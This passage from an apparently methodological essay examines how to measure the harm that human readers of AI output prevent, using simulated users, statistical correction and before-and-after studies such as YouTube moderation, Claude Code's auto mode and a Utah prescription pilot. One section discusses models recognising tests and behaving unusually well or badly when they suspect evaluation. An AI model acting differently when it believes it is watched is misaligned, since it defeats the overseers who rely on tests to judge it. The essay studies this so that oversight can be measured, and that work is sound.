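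Small choices can spoil the comparison. If the brief contains the correct result, the simulated employee will catch errors that no real employee could. If the tested model asks a question in the unread condition, nobody is there to answer, so the researcher has to choose a standard reply, such as telling the model to use its own judgement. Medical advice doesn't produce a change in a computer system that the researcher can score, so a simulated patient must also state what it would do next, and the researcher scores that action. In the unread condition, the patient is assumed to follow the advice exactly.

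The researcher can also measure catching and steering separately. When a dangerous output first appears in a run with a reader, she pauses the session and copies the session. In one copy the output takes effect, and in the other it goes to the simulated reader. The copies are identical up to that point, so any consistent difference in harm comes from the reader's response to that output. Most of the remaining protection comes from what the reader had told the model earlier.

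No patient takes a wrong dose in such a study, and anyone with the same models can repeat it. It is also practical when harms are rare. Testing model A, the safer model in the two-model example, takes about 23,500 outputs per group, and software can read that many far more easily than nurses can.

A researcher who uses a simulated reader has to assume that it stops the same outputs as people, supplies the same facts and makes the same mistakes. She also has to assume that the tested model treats the simulated reader as it would treat a person. Most of the evidence on these assumptions comes from customer service, medical advice and trivia questions, not from people reviewing dangerous output.

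### Good advice that people lose

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify the likely condition and choose a course of action, such as seeing a doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any other source they liked.

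Tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, they did no better than the people who used other sources.

If we count every wrong course of action as a harm, the models alone caused harm in 43.7% of cases and people using them in more than 55.8%, so the formula for protection gives −12 percentage points or worse. Some of this loss happened before the model wrote anything, so reading doesn't account for all of it. The models tested alone worked from scenarios that doctors had written, while in the conversations they had only what participants told them. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that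 participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and that they struggled to tell good advice from bad when an answer contained both.

A person who reads a model's output before it takes effect can filter out good output as well as bad, so human mediation does not always protect against harm. A simulation that scores only whether the reader stops dangerous output does not measure the loss of good output. The researcher should include tasks in which the model's advice is right and following it prevents harm, and count how often the simulated reader drops or misunderstands that advice.

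Bean and colleagues also found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with people. One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient has learned a lot of medicine, so it mentions symptoms, such as a stiff neck, that a real patient would leave out. The three models they tested are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, so the gap between models and their users may have changed, but a better model doesn't by itself make the simulated patient more like a real one.

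Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with human users before public deployment. Munns and Meyer (2026), in *SIM-UT*, recommend testing with simulated users as standard practice for medical triage chatbots, after testing three WhatsApp services in India, South Africa and Kenya. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A simulated patient who sends misspelt one-word answers may reveal that a chatbot misses an emergency, and one plausible conversation in which this happens is enough to justify fixing the chatbot. Estimating how many patients would come to harm is much harder, because the simulated patients must make each kind of mistake as often as real ones do.

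### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. The agent changes airline bookings or shop orders and has to obey company policy. The people played the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

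An index of similarity to people, from 0 to 100, combines six scores. Four cover how the simulated customers write, how much information they give, how they handle uncertainty and how they react when things go wrong. The other two cover how the simulated customers rate the agent and how closely the agent's success rate with them matches its success rate with people. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

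For a study of protection, how customers react to errors matters more than the total. Real customers complained in phrases like "This is ridiculous", while simulators more often politely proposed another approach. GPT-4o changed approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. However, Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted words and phrases across all turns, including those where the agent had done nothing wrong, so the counts show that simulators push back less in general but don't measure how many errors they let through.

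The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. If every failure were a harm and the agent failed half of its tasks when it had no customer to talk to, people would prevent 13.6 failures per 100 tasks and the most favourable simulator would prevent 27.8. Simulators make the agent's job easier by giving complete information early and never acting impatient.

The automatic score is open to question. It marks a task as failed unless the final database matches one expected result. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. A script that checks for harm should therefore look for specific damage instead of treating every departure from the expected result as harmful. The simulated reader's opinion is not an adequate substitute, because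 GPT-5.1's overall rating of the agent was higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

Better instructions may not solve the problem. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to write a more lifelike persona for GPT-5-mini. Some of its habits became more human, but others became less human, which lowered its similarity index from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated customers also match some groups of people more closely than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, then measured how far its success rate with people differed from this at each level. The average difference was 11.7 percentage points for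 white Americans who speak Standard American English and 20.3 for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 18.9 points for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans.

These figures probably exaggerate the simulator's error, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs both to sort the tasks and to measure success with the simulator. An agent that really succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task will then look impossible. Such tasks would seem easier with people even if the simulator matched people perfectly. But reusing the runs can't easily explain why the error was larger for some groups, because the simulated results were the same for all of them.

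A simulator can get the overall rate of harm nearly right while being wrong about which tasks need a human reader. The 18 tasks had a simulated success rate of 50% by construction, close to the 45.2% that the agent achieved with American participants. But with people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

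The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulators. Tests with simulated readers may therefore miss much of the harm that people cause by misunderstanding. Results also depend on which model simulates the user. The same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

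### Whether simulated readers rely on answers as people do

Unlike these customer-service studies, the 2025 Rel-A.I. study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues directly measured whether people trust an answer. The researchers showed 50 people trivia questions on five subjects, each with only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". These openings expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the agent's hidden answer or look up the answer themselves.

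Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated the study with language models in place of the participants. In one version, the models stated whether they would rely on an answer. In the other, Wang and Hu calculated the probability that the model would choose to rely on it, averaged over both orders of the two options. The table gives the share of college mathematics answers that people and three of the models relied on. The figures for Mistral Small come from the probability version.

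| Certainty of the wording | People | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 mini | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90.1% | 9.9% | 94.8% | 43.2% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 3.3% | 94.8% | 35.0% |
| Weak | 14.6% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 13.5% |

If the hidden answers were wrong and looking them up always revealed the right one, people would avoid about 10% of the confidently worded errors. Mistral 7B would avoid 90%, so a study that used it as the reader would overstate protection ninefold. A study that used Phi 3.5 mini would understate protection against weakly worded errors, because the model would avoid 17% of them while people would avoid 85%.

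Mistral Small was the most accurate model in the probability version, but its reliance rates still differed from the human ones by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Wang and Hu also tested whether the models reproduced differences between subjects, such as people's greater reliance on answers about mathematics than about law. Mistral Small's estimates of these differences were off by an average of 8.3 points, whereas assuming that the subject makes no difference would give an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of 50 people would differ from the first by about 3.5 points.

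Giving the models varied personalities had mixed results. Phi 3.5 mini's error in the reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2 points.

Newer models might do better, since Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, none near the current frontier. The human data are also limited. The original study did not release the participants' individual choices or a record of which question went with which wording, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairing and could only approximate the uncertainty in the human rates. They also disclose that AI research agents helped substantially with the experiments and the manuscript, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

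Even a perfect match between simulated and human readers would answer only part of the question. Participants don't see the answer itself, so Rel-A.I. measures how people respond to an answer's tone, but not whether they would notice dangerous content.

### Which way the errors push the estimate

A simulated reader that accepts bad work makes protection look too small, one that knows more than the user makes it look too large, and the same simulator can do both. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed real sessions in which people had asked agents to build things such as apps and designs. One person wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. The simulated user called the result "perfect" both in a replay where the agent delivered image files and in one where it gave only instructions for making them elsewhere.

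Another person wanted a program that displays a gunsight over a video game. The real user reported that the display was "just like not updating". The simulated user, played by the model GPT-5.6 Terra, identified a programming mistake and told the agent which lines to fix. Across all sessions, Terra's messages contained code 3.46 times as often as those of real users.

The table shows how these faults affect the estimate when 20 of every 1,000 tasks would end in harm without a reader. The numbers are invented.

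| Reader | Harms prevented by steering | Dangerous outputs caught | Harms left | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4 | 8 of 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Simulator that accepts too much | 4 | 4 of 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Simulator that knows too much | 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Simulator with both faults | 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 | 12 |

The simulator with both faults gives the right total, but only for this model. A new model might produce 20 dangerous outputs that more information from the user can't prevent. If people still catch half of them, they will prevent 10 harms. The simulator catches only a fifth, so it will give an estimate of 4.

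The estimate also depends on when the simulated user volunteers facts. Facts given in its replies reduce harm only in the read condition, which inflates the estimate. If it puts them all in the opening request, the unattended model benefits too, so a reader has less harm left to prevent and protection looks too small. Using real users' opening requests avoids the second problem.

Simulated readers' lack of fatigue is another source of bias. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that some researchers welcome simulated respondents because they don't tire of long questionnaires. But people reviewing permission prompts catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so a study will overestimate the protection people provide if its simulated reader judges the three-hundredth prompt as carefully as the first.

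A high score for realism doesn't rule out any of these faults. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) divides the realism of simulated users into eight dimensions, from emotion to spelling mistakes. Only some, such as the user's knowledge and feedback to the chatbot, are directly relevant to whether a reader would catch an error. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately spoiled a simulator in ten ways, such as telling it to approve broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores were higher for the simulator that approved broken work than for the original.

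The new measures from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten. But when only half of the conversations came from the simulator that approved broken work, their measures of group behaviour did no better than chance at telling the mixture from the original. A more direct check is to show people and the simulator the same planted errors. If both catch 40% of the errors, but different ones, the simulator will probably fail when the errors change.

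### When the model recognises the test

The tested model may also behave differently because it detects the simulation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two measures of this. Unprompted evaluation awareness means the model mentions being tested in its reasoning or output. Prompted evaluation awareness is its ability to tell tests from real use when asked. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many dangerous tasks do not yet come up in real use.

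*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines the written reasoning of several recent models in simulated computer environments. Most of the models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated in a majority of their samples. For every model except GPT-6 Astra, statements that the services were real outnumbered statements that they were simulated. Simulated people may be easier or harder to recognise than simulated services.

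A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. The model may take harmful actions more freely if it concludes that the files aren't real, or behave unusually well if it concludes that someone is testing its safety.

If a model detects the test, the effect on estimated protection depends on whether it does so in both conditions or only with simulated readers. If model B from the two-model example detects the test in both conditions and halves its dangerous output, absolute protection halves too, while relative protection stays the same. If it detects the test only with simulated readers, it still causes 10 harms per 1,000 outputs unread, but 0.5 instead of 1 with readers, so absolute protection rises from 9 to 9.5. The second case is plausible because the simulated reader's style provides clues. In the τ-bench comparison, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0%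 of its turns and people in 15.3%.

To measure the problem, a researcher can show the tested model equal numbers of conversations with real and simulated users on similar tasks and ask it which are which. If it is right about half the time, it can't reliably tell them apart. She can also run the same session with different introductions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists pairs such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". If the rate of harm changes with the introduction, the simulation may not predict what the model does with real users. Searching the model's reasoning for mentions of a test isn't enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

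### Correcting a large simulation with a small human sample

Researchers often check a simulator against people on a few tasks and then trust it on the rest. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can't guarantee a valid estimate, however close the match. They cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels agreed with human ones 90% of the time. The analysis built on those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happens when the errors are related to whatever the researcher is comparing. In a study of protection, the simulator's errors are always related to the comparison, because the simulated reader is present in only one of the two conditions.

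Simulations also tend to find effects that people don't show. Hullman and colleagues review work by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that simulated writers behaved in an exaggerated way that made their preferences easy to infer, but the algorithms designed to infer them brought real writers no benefit. Similarly, a warning label that makes simulated readers much more careful might not make real readers any more careful.

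Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. In a study of protection, only the read condition needs correcting, because the unread condition contains no reader to simulate. The researcher randomly selects *n* tasks and has both people and the simulated reader do them. The simulated reader alone does another *N* tasks of the same kind. The corrected rate of harm with readers is

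H = Ȳ − λ(S̄ₙ − S̄ₙₑw),

where Ȳ is the rate of harm with people on the *n* shared tasks, S̄ₙ is the rate with the simulated reader on the same tasks, and S̄ₙₑw is its rate on the *N* others. The difference in brackets shows whether the shared tasks happened to be more dangerous than the rest. The number λ determines how much weight this information gets. If the simulated results are unrelated to the human ones, λ should be zero, and the formula returns the human rate unchanged.

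Suppose a researcher tests a model on a set of especially dangerous tasks, and it causes harm in 60% of them when nobody reads its output. In 10,000 tasks with a simulated reader, the rate is 30%, so the simulation alone gives an estimate of 30 percentage points of protection. She then has people do 200 randomly chosen tasks and runs the same tasks separately with the simulated reader. Harm follows in 88 tasks (44%) with people and in 64 (32%) with the simulated reader. These counts include 44 tasks that led to harm in both runs.

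The weight that makes the estimate most precise is

λ = cov(Y, S) / [var(S) × (1 + n/N)].

Here the covariance of the human and simulated results is 0.22 − 0.44 × 0.32 = 0.079, the variance of the simulated results is 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.218, and λ is 0.36. The corrected rate of harm with readers is 44 − 0.36 × (32 − 30) = 43.3%. Protection is therefore 16.7 percentage points, just over half the simulated estimate.

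The correction removes a large bias but adds little precision. The 200 human results alone would give a rate of 44% with a margin of error of 6.9 points, and the combined estimate has a margin of 6.5. If ρ is the correlation between the human and simulated results, the combined data are worth

n / [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

human results. In the example ρ is 0.34, so the 200 human results and 10,200 simulated ones are together worth about 226 human results. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be worth about 970.

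Gains in practice have been similarly small. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Applying the method to two social surveys gained up to 14%. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends the method to more complicated prediction errors, but people are hard to predict, which limits the gain from any correction.

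The method works only if the people doing the shared tasks resemble the product's users and nobody has tuned the simulator on those people's answers. If the rate of harm is 1 in 1,000, 200 ordinary tasks would probably contain none. The researcher can therefore give people more of the tasks in which harm is likely, provided she records each task's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. She needs a new human sample for each new version of the tested model, since its errors may be harder for people to notice than for the simulator.

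A researcher who has enough human data to correct a simulator may also have enough to do without it. In that case, simulated readers are more useful for deciding which tasks to give to people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend first using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easier and harder tasks from every domain.

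## Before-and-after studies when review is removed

When a company stops asking people to approve a model's output, researchers can compare the harm before and after the change among real users, rather than in a simulation. But companies rarely time such a change to suit researchers, and other things tend to change along with it. Most of the work in these studies is separating the effect of removing human review from the effects of those other changes.

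The simplest estimate of protection is the difference between the average harm rates in the two periods:

protection = Ȳ(after) − Ȳ(before).

This is correct if the harm rate would have stayed the same with the readers still in place.

### YouTube's shift to automated moderation

YouTube reduced human review in 2020 and published some results. Its automated systems, which were not chatbots or agents, flag videos that may break its rules, and human reviewers normally check them. The harm here is the removal of a video that broke no rules. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, so the company let its systems remove many videos that no human had checked. The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter under this arrangement.

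Appeals rose from 166,000 in the first quarter to 325,000 in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube reinstated 25% of the appealed videos in the first quarter (roughly 40,000) and 50% in the second (roughly 160,000). A simple before-and-after comparison would give an estimate of about 120,000 wrongful removals prevented by reviewers each quarter.

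That may be too high, because YouTube also chose to remove more content at the same time, and accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals in those areas more than tripled. Some of the extra mistakes came from this decision, and the published figures don't separate them from the mistakes that the usual reviewers would have caught.

The estimate may also be far too low, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. They had less reason to appeal because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against an account) for videos that no human had reviewed. YouTube says that its reviewers clear millions of automatically flagged videos in a normal quarter. If the automated systems had removed all of those, the reviewers' contribution would be in the millions.

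YouTube later brought human moderators back, as Search Engine Journal's *YouTube removed twice as many videos after switch to AI moderation* reports. Such a reversal gives researchers a second test. If wrongful removals fall again when the reviewers return, coincidence is a less likely explanation for the original rise. But if YouTube also narrowed its criteria for removal in the same weeks, the reversal has the same confounder as the original change.

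### Allowing for trends and for events that affect everyone

Harm rates often have a trend of their own, for instance because models improve. An interrupted time series allows for this by using many measurements before and after the change instead of two averages. The usual equation is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ.

Yₜ is the harm rate in week *t*, *T* is the week in which review ends, and Dₜ is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. eₜ is what the equation leaves unexplained. Neighbouring weeks tend to be similar, and the analyst has to allow for this when calculating the margin of error.

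Suppose better models reduce harm by 0.1 per 10,000 sessions every week, from 4.0 twelve weeks before the change to 2.9 in the last week before it. Removing review then adds 0.5 to every later week. Average harm is 3.45 over the twelve weeks before the change and 2.75 over the twelve weeks after it, so a simple comparison makes the removal look beneficial. A time-series analysis gives the correct jump of 0.5, provided that the old trend would have continued and nothing else affected harm when review ended.

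A difference-in-differences study relaxes the second assumption by adding a group that kept its readers:

protection = [Ȳ(switched, after) − Ȳ(switched, before)] − [Ȳ(comparison, after) − Ȳ(comparison, before)].

If harm rises from 2.0 to 2.7 per 10,000 sessions in the switched group and from 1.0 to 1.3 in the comparison group, the estimate is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per 10,000 sessions. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the switch, harm in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

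The "same amount" assumption affects the estimate. An event that affects everyone, such as a new model, might multiply harm by 1.3 instead of adding 0.3. The switched group would then have gone from 2.0 to 2.6 anyway, and losing its readers added only 0.1. Both estimates fit the same four numbers, and it is difficult to choose between them unless the groups start at similar levels or the researcher has a long series from before the switch.

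### The change of default in Claude Code

A recent change to Claude Code would suit this design. On 14 August 2026, auto mode replaced manual mode as the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026) reported the change that day in *PSA*, for 9to5Mac. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider still had to choose auto mode themselves. They used the same product, so they could serve as the comparison group.

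Nobody appears to have published such a study. In late November, Anthropic's announcement still contained only results from before the switch. Anthropic could run the following study with its own records.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Switched group | Accounts on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Comparison group | Enterprise, API and cloud-provider accounts whose administrators had not already made auto mode the default |
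| Before | 13 July to 6 August 2026 |
| Left out | 7 to 13 August |
| After | 14 August until Anthropic changed the default for the comparison group |
| Outcome | Serious harm that the user had not asked for, in a random sample of all sessions |
| Estimate | Change in the switched group minus change in the comparison group |

The baseline is short because auto mode arrived in stages. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the original preview for Team users to 24 March and general availability to 10 July. Anthropic opened it to the Pro plan in May and let customers of three cloud providers opt in during the first week of June (Anthropic, 2026). These steps probably moved sessions out of manual mode at different times in different groups. Starting the baseline on 13 July avoids them but leaves less than four weeks for checking whether the trends were parallel, so a researcher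 should also plot the longer series with the stages marked.

The before-and-after comparison should exclude the week from 7 August. Anthropic announced the new default that day and stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the classifier's tokens, so some probably switched early.

The end of the study is harder to date. Anthropic planned to extend the default to Enterprise and API users within about a month. Its documentation page *Permission modes* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283, but doesn't say when that version was released. Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* (2026) used version 2.1.248 on 10 September, so version 2.1.283 probably came out after that. The comparison should end for everyone on the day version 2.1.283 was released, because people who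 update their software quickly may also work differently.

Each account stays in its original group, as the nurses' drafts did in the randomised trial, even if the user goes straight back to manual mode after a bad experience or for risky work.

The new default can also raise harm per session merely by making sessions longer. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions in parallel. A good study would therefore report harm per 1,000 actions and harm per account per week as well. The weekly figure includes the effect of people adapting to the new mode, which the per-action figure mostly leaves out.

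Later rollouts could also be studied, but they are less promising. When Enterprise sessions switched, the Pro, Max and Team plans had already switched, so they would be a poor comparison group. If their users were still learning to give Claude riskier work, their harm rate would still have been rising, which would hide a similar rise among Enterprise users. According to Anthropic, organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health privacy, still start in manual mode. They could serve as the comparison group instead, though they are probably more cautious than most.

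On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed. Anthropic's *Release notes* don't list the change through the end of November, so a researcher would have to get the actual dates from the company. Anthropic also merged its chat and agent products, for Pro and Max in September and for Enterprise on 23 October, according to its *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). Enterprise users, the obvious comparison group, therefore got a different product just before the other users were due to lose their prompts.

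### Dilution when only some sessions lose their reader

The new default couldn't remove human review from sessions that already started in bypass permissions mode, which made up 25% of interactive sessions in June. It also didn't affect users who had pinned a different default, unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. The average change in harm across all sessions is therefore smaller than the change in the sessions that lost review.

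If *m* is the share of sessions with manual review, the correction is

effect per session that lost review = change in harm / (*m* before − *m* after).

If the share of sessions with manual review fell from 75% to 35% in the difference-in-differences example, the rise of 0.4 harms per 10,000 sessions amounts to 0.4 / 0.40 = 1 additional harm per 10,000 sessions that lost review. These numbers are hypothetical. The calculation assumes that the switch caused the whole rise, that it had no effect on the other sessions, and that the share with manual review stayed constant in the comparison group.

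| What is different | Calculation | Effect per 10,000 sessions that lost review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 / 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Only 60% of sessions had manual review at the start | 0.4 / 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Manual review also fell by 10 points in the comparison group | 0.4 / 0.30 | 1.3 |
| 10% of all sessions moved from bypass to auto mode, which prevents 2 harms per 10,000 of them | (0.4 + 0.2) / 0.40 | 1.5 |

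Each of these complications is plausible. The 75% covers all sessions except the bypass sessions, including some that were already in auto mode or in a mode that approves file edits automatically. Enterprise users could opt in to auto mode during the study. The one-time offer went to people with other defaults, so some who had been working with no checks may have gained a classifier.

Manual mode doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the commands either. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Review was also declining gradually before Anthropic changed anything. In June, about half of active command-line users had rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, it would have grown another 10 points in the ten weeks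 before the switch.

Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, such as one that approves every Python command. For someone with that rule, switching to auto mode added a classifier to check Python commands that had previously run unchecked. A study that compared sessions only by mode would count this as the loss of a human reader. Classifying each action by whether a prompt appeared avoids this mistake.

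### A classifier took over from the reader

Even when we correct for the dilution, the estimate compares human reviewers with a classifier, as the comparison of flagged sessions did. Harm might therefore fall after the switch even if the reviewers had been preventing much of it.

A researcher could recover the readers' own contribution by measuring the classifier's. If *h* is the harm that people prevent and *k* the harm that the classifier prevents, the effect of the switch is *h* − *k*, so

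*h* = effect of the switch + *k*.

To estimate *k*, she could replay the session from each block with the classifier off, much as Waymo replayed its operators' takeovers. If the blocks prevented 5 harms per 10,000 sessions and harms still rose by 1 per 10,000 after the switch, people had been preventing 6. Counting the blocks isn't enough. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of one company's sessions included a denial, but we don't know how many of the denied actions would have done any damage.

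This calculation also assumes that the agent would be equally dangerous in both modes if nobody checked it. That may not hold because, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. If this leads to more mistakes, *h* will include harm that people used to prevent by answering questions, and it would be wrong to credit the permission prompts with preventing it.

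The classifier also changed. For example, from version 2.1.257 it blocked certain attempts to obtain a cloud server's credentials, and version 2.1.261 added a rule about links that carry private content. The estimate for September may therefore describe a better classifier than the one that took over in August.

### New models, news and other events in the same weeks

Anthropic released new models within weeks of the switch. The comparison would cancel their effect if both groups adopted them equally fast and the models changed harm by the same amount in each. But large organisations often test a new model before allowing it, so Pro users may have had safer models sooner. This would hide some of the harm from losing review. The researcher could include only sessions that used one model version throughout the study, although people who stay with an old model may not be typical.

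Publicised incidents involving AI agents may also have affected the groups differently. Suppose the switch did nothing, but Enterprise security teams tightened their rules after the news, which cut harm there from 1.0 to 0.5 per 10,000 sessions. If harm stayed at 2.0 in the switched group, the estimate would be 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, which we would wrongly attribute to the loss of human review. News can also make people report accidents they would have kept to themselves a month earlier. Grading a fixed random share of transcripts avoids this reporting problem, provided the graders use the same standard every week and don't know the date.

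One check is to measure harm that a permission prompt could hardly have prevented, such as a wrong explanation in the agent's text. If that harm also rises more in the switched group, something other than the loss of prompts is probably responsible. A second check is to follow Pro users who had pinned manual mode. They had access to the same models and read the same news as other Pro users, but kept their prompts. They probably care more about safety than average, but this matters less here than in a simple comparison because the study uses only the change in their harm rate.

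Short periods when review is restored would also help. Anthropic says it sometimes turns auto mode off temporarily from its servers, and new sessions then start in manual mode. If an outage of auto mode had nothing to do with what users were doing, the sessions that began during it would be a good comparison for those that began just before and after. But very few serious harms would occur in an outage of a few hours, so a researcher would need to study many outages or measure a more common outcome, such as lost work.

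Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by moving accounts to the new default on randomly chosen dates over, say, six weeks. New models and news would then have reached switched and unswitched accounts on the same plan at the same time.

### Removing review only after good results

Regulators and hospitals are unlikely to remove review for everyone at once. They would rather have people check a system's early cases and relax the checks if it does well. This is sensible, but it makes before-and-after comparisons misleading.

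Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In a pilot that began in January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic asks patients about side effects and changes in their health, then recommends whether to renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would check the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the plan for the second phase was to check a 10% sample.

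Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that in October Utah still required a doctor to approve every prescription renewal in advance, so there is no "after" period to study yet. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Because a physician authorised every renewal, we can't tell how much of that good record comes from the AI.

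The first phase gives some direct evidence on review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician looked at the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests the AI would recommend renewing 720, the first physician would hold back about 65, and both physicians would have doubts about roughly 22.

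Those 22 are not 22 prevented injuries. The Office says that Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. We also don't know how many dangerous renewals both the physicians and the AI approved, so we can't calculate a catch rate from these figures.

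Now suppose the state removes review only if the early results are good. Many pilots use equally safe systems that each recommend a dangerous renewal for 10 of every 1,000 patients, and physicians catch half of these. An independent audit counts all dangerous recommendations among the first 250 patients in each pilot, and the state removes review in pilots with at most one. About 29% of the pilots pass by luck.

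| Per 1,000 patients | True average | In the pilots that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous recommendations during review | 10 | 2.9 |
| Harms during review | 5 | 1.4 |
| Harms after review ends | 10 | 10 |
| Protection | 5 | 8.6 |

The pilots that passed had, by chance, unusually low rates of dangerous recommendations. After review is removed, harm rises partly because physicians no longer check the recommendations and partly because those rates return to normal, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A before-and-after study attributes the whole increase to the loss of review, so it overstates protection by more than 70%.

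Comparing the systems that lost review with those that kept it leads to the opposite mistake. If the state removes review from systems that really are safer, review will seem to increase harm, as it did at the firm whose staff read only the high-stakes outputs.

The system and its tasks can also change between phases. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list after criticism, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. If physicians check only a random 10% of cases in the later phase and notice half of the dangerous ones they check, they will find 0.5 per 1,000 patients when the true number is 10. An analyst who doesn't multiply by 20 to correct for this would wrongly conclude that the system had become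 much safer.

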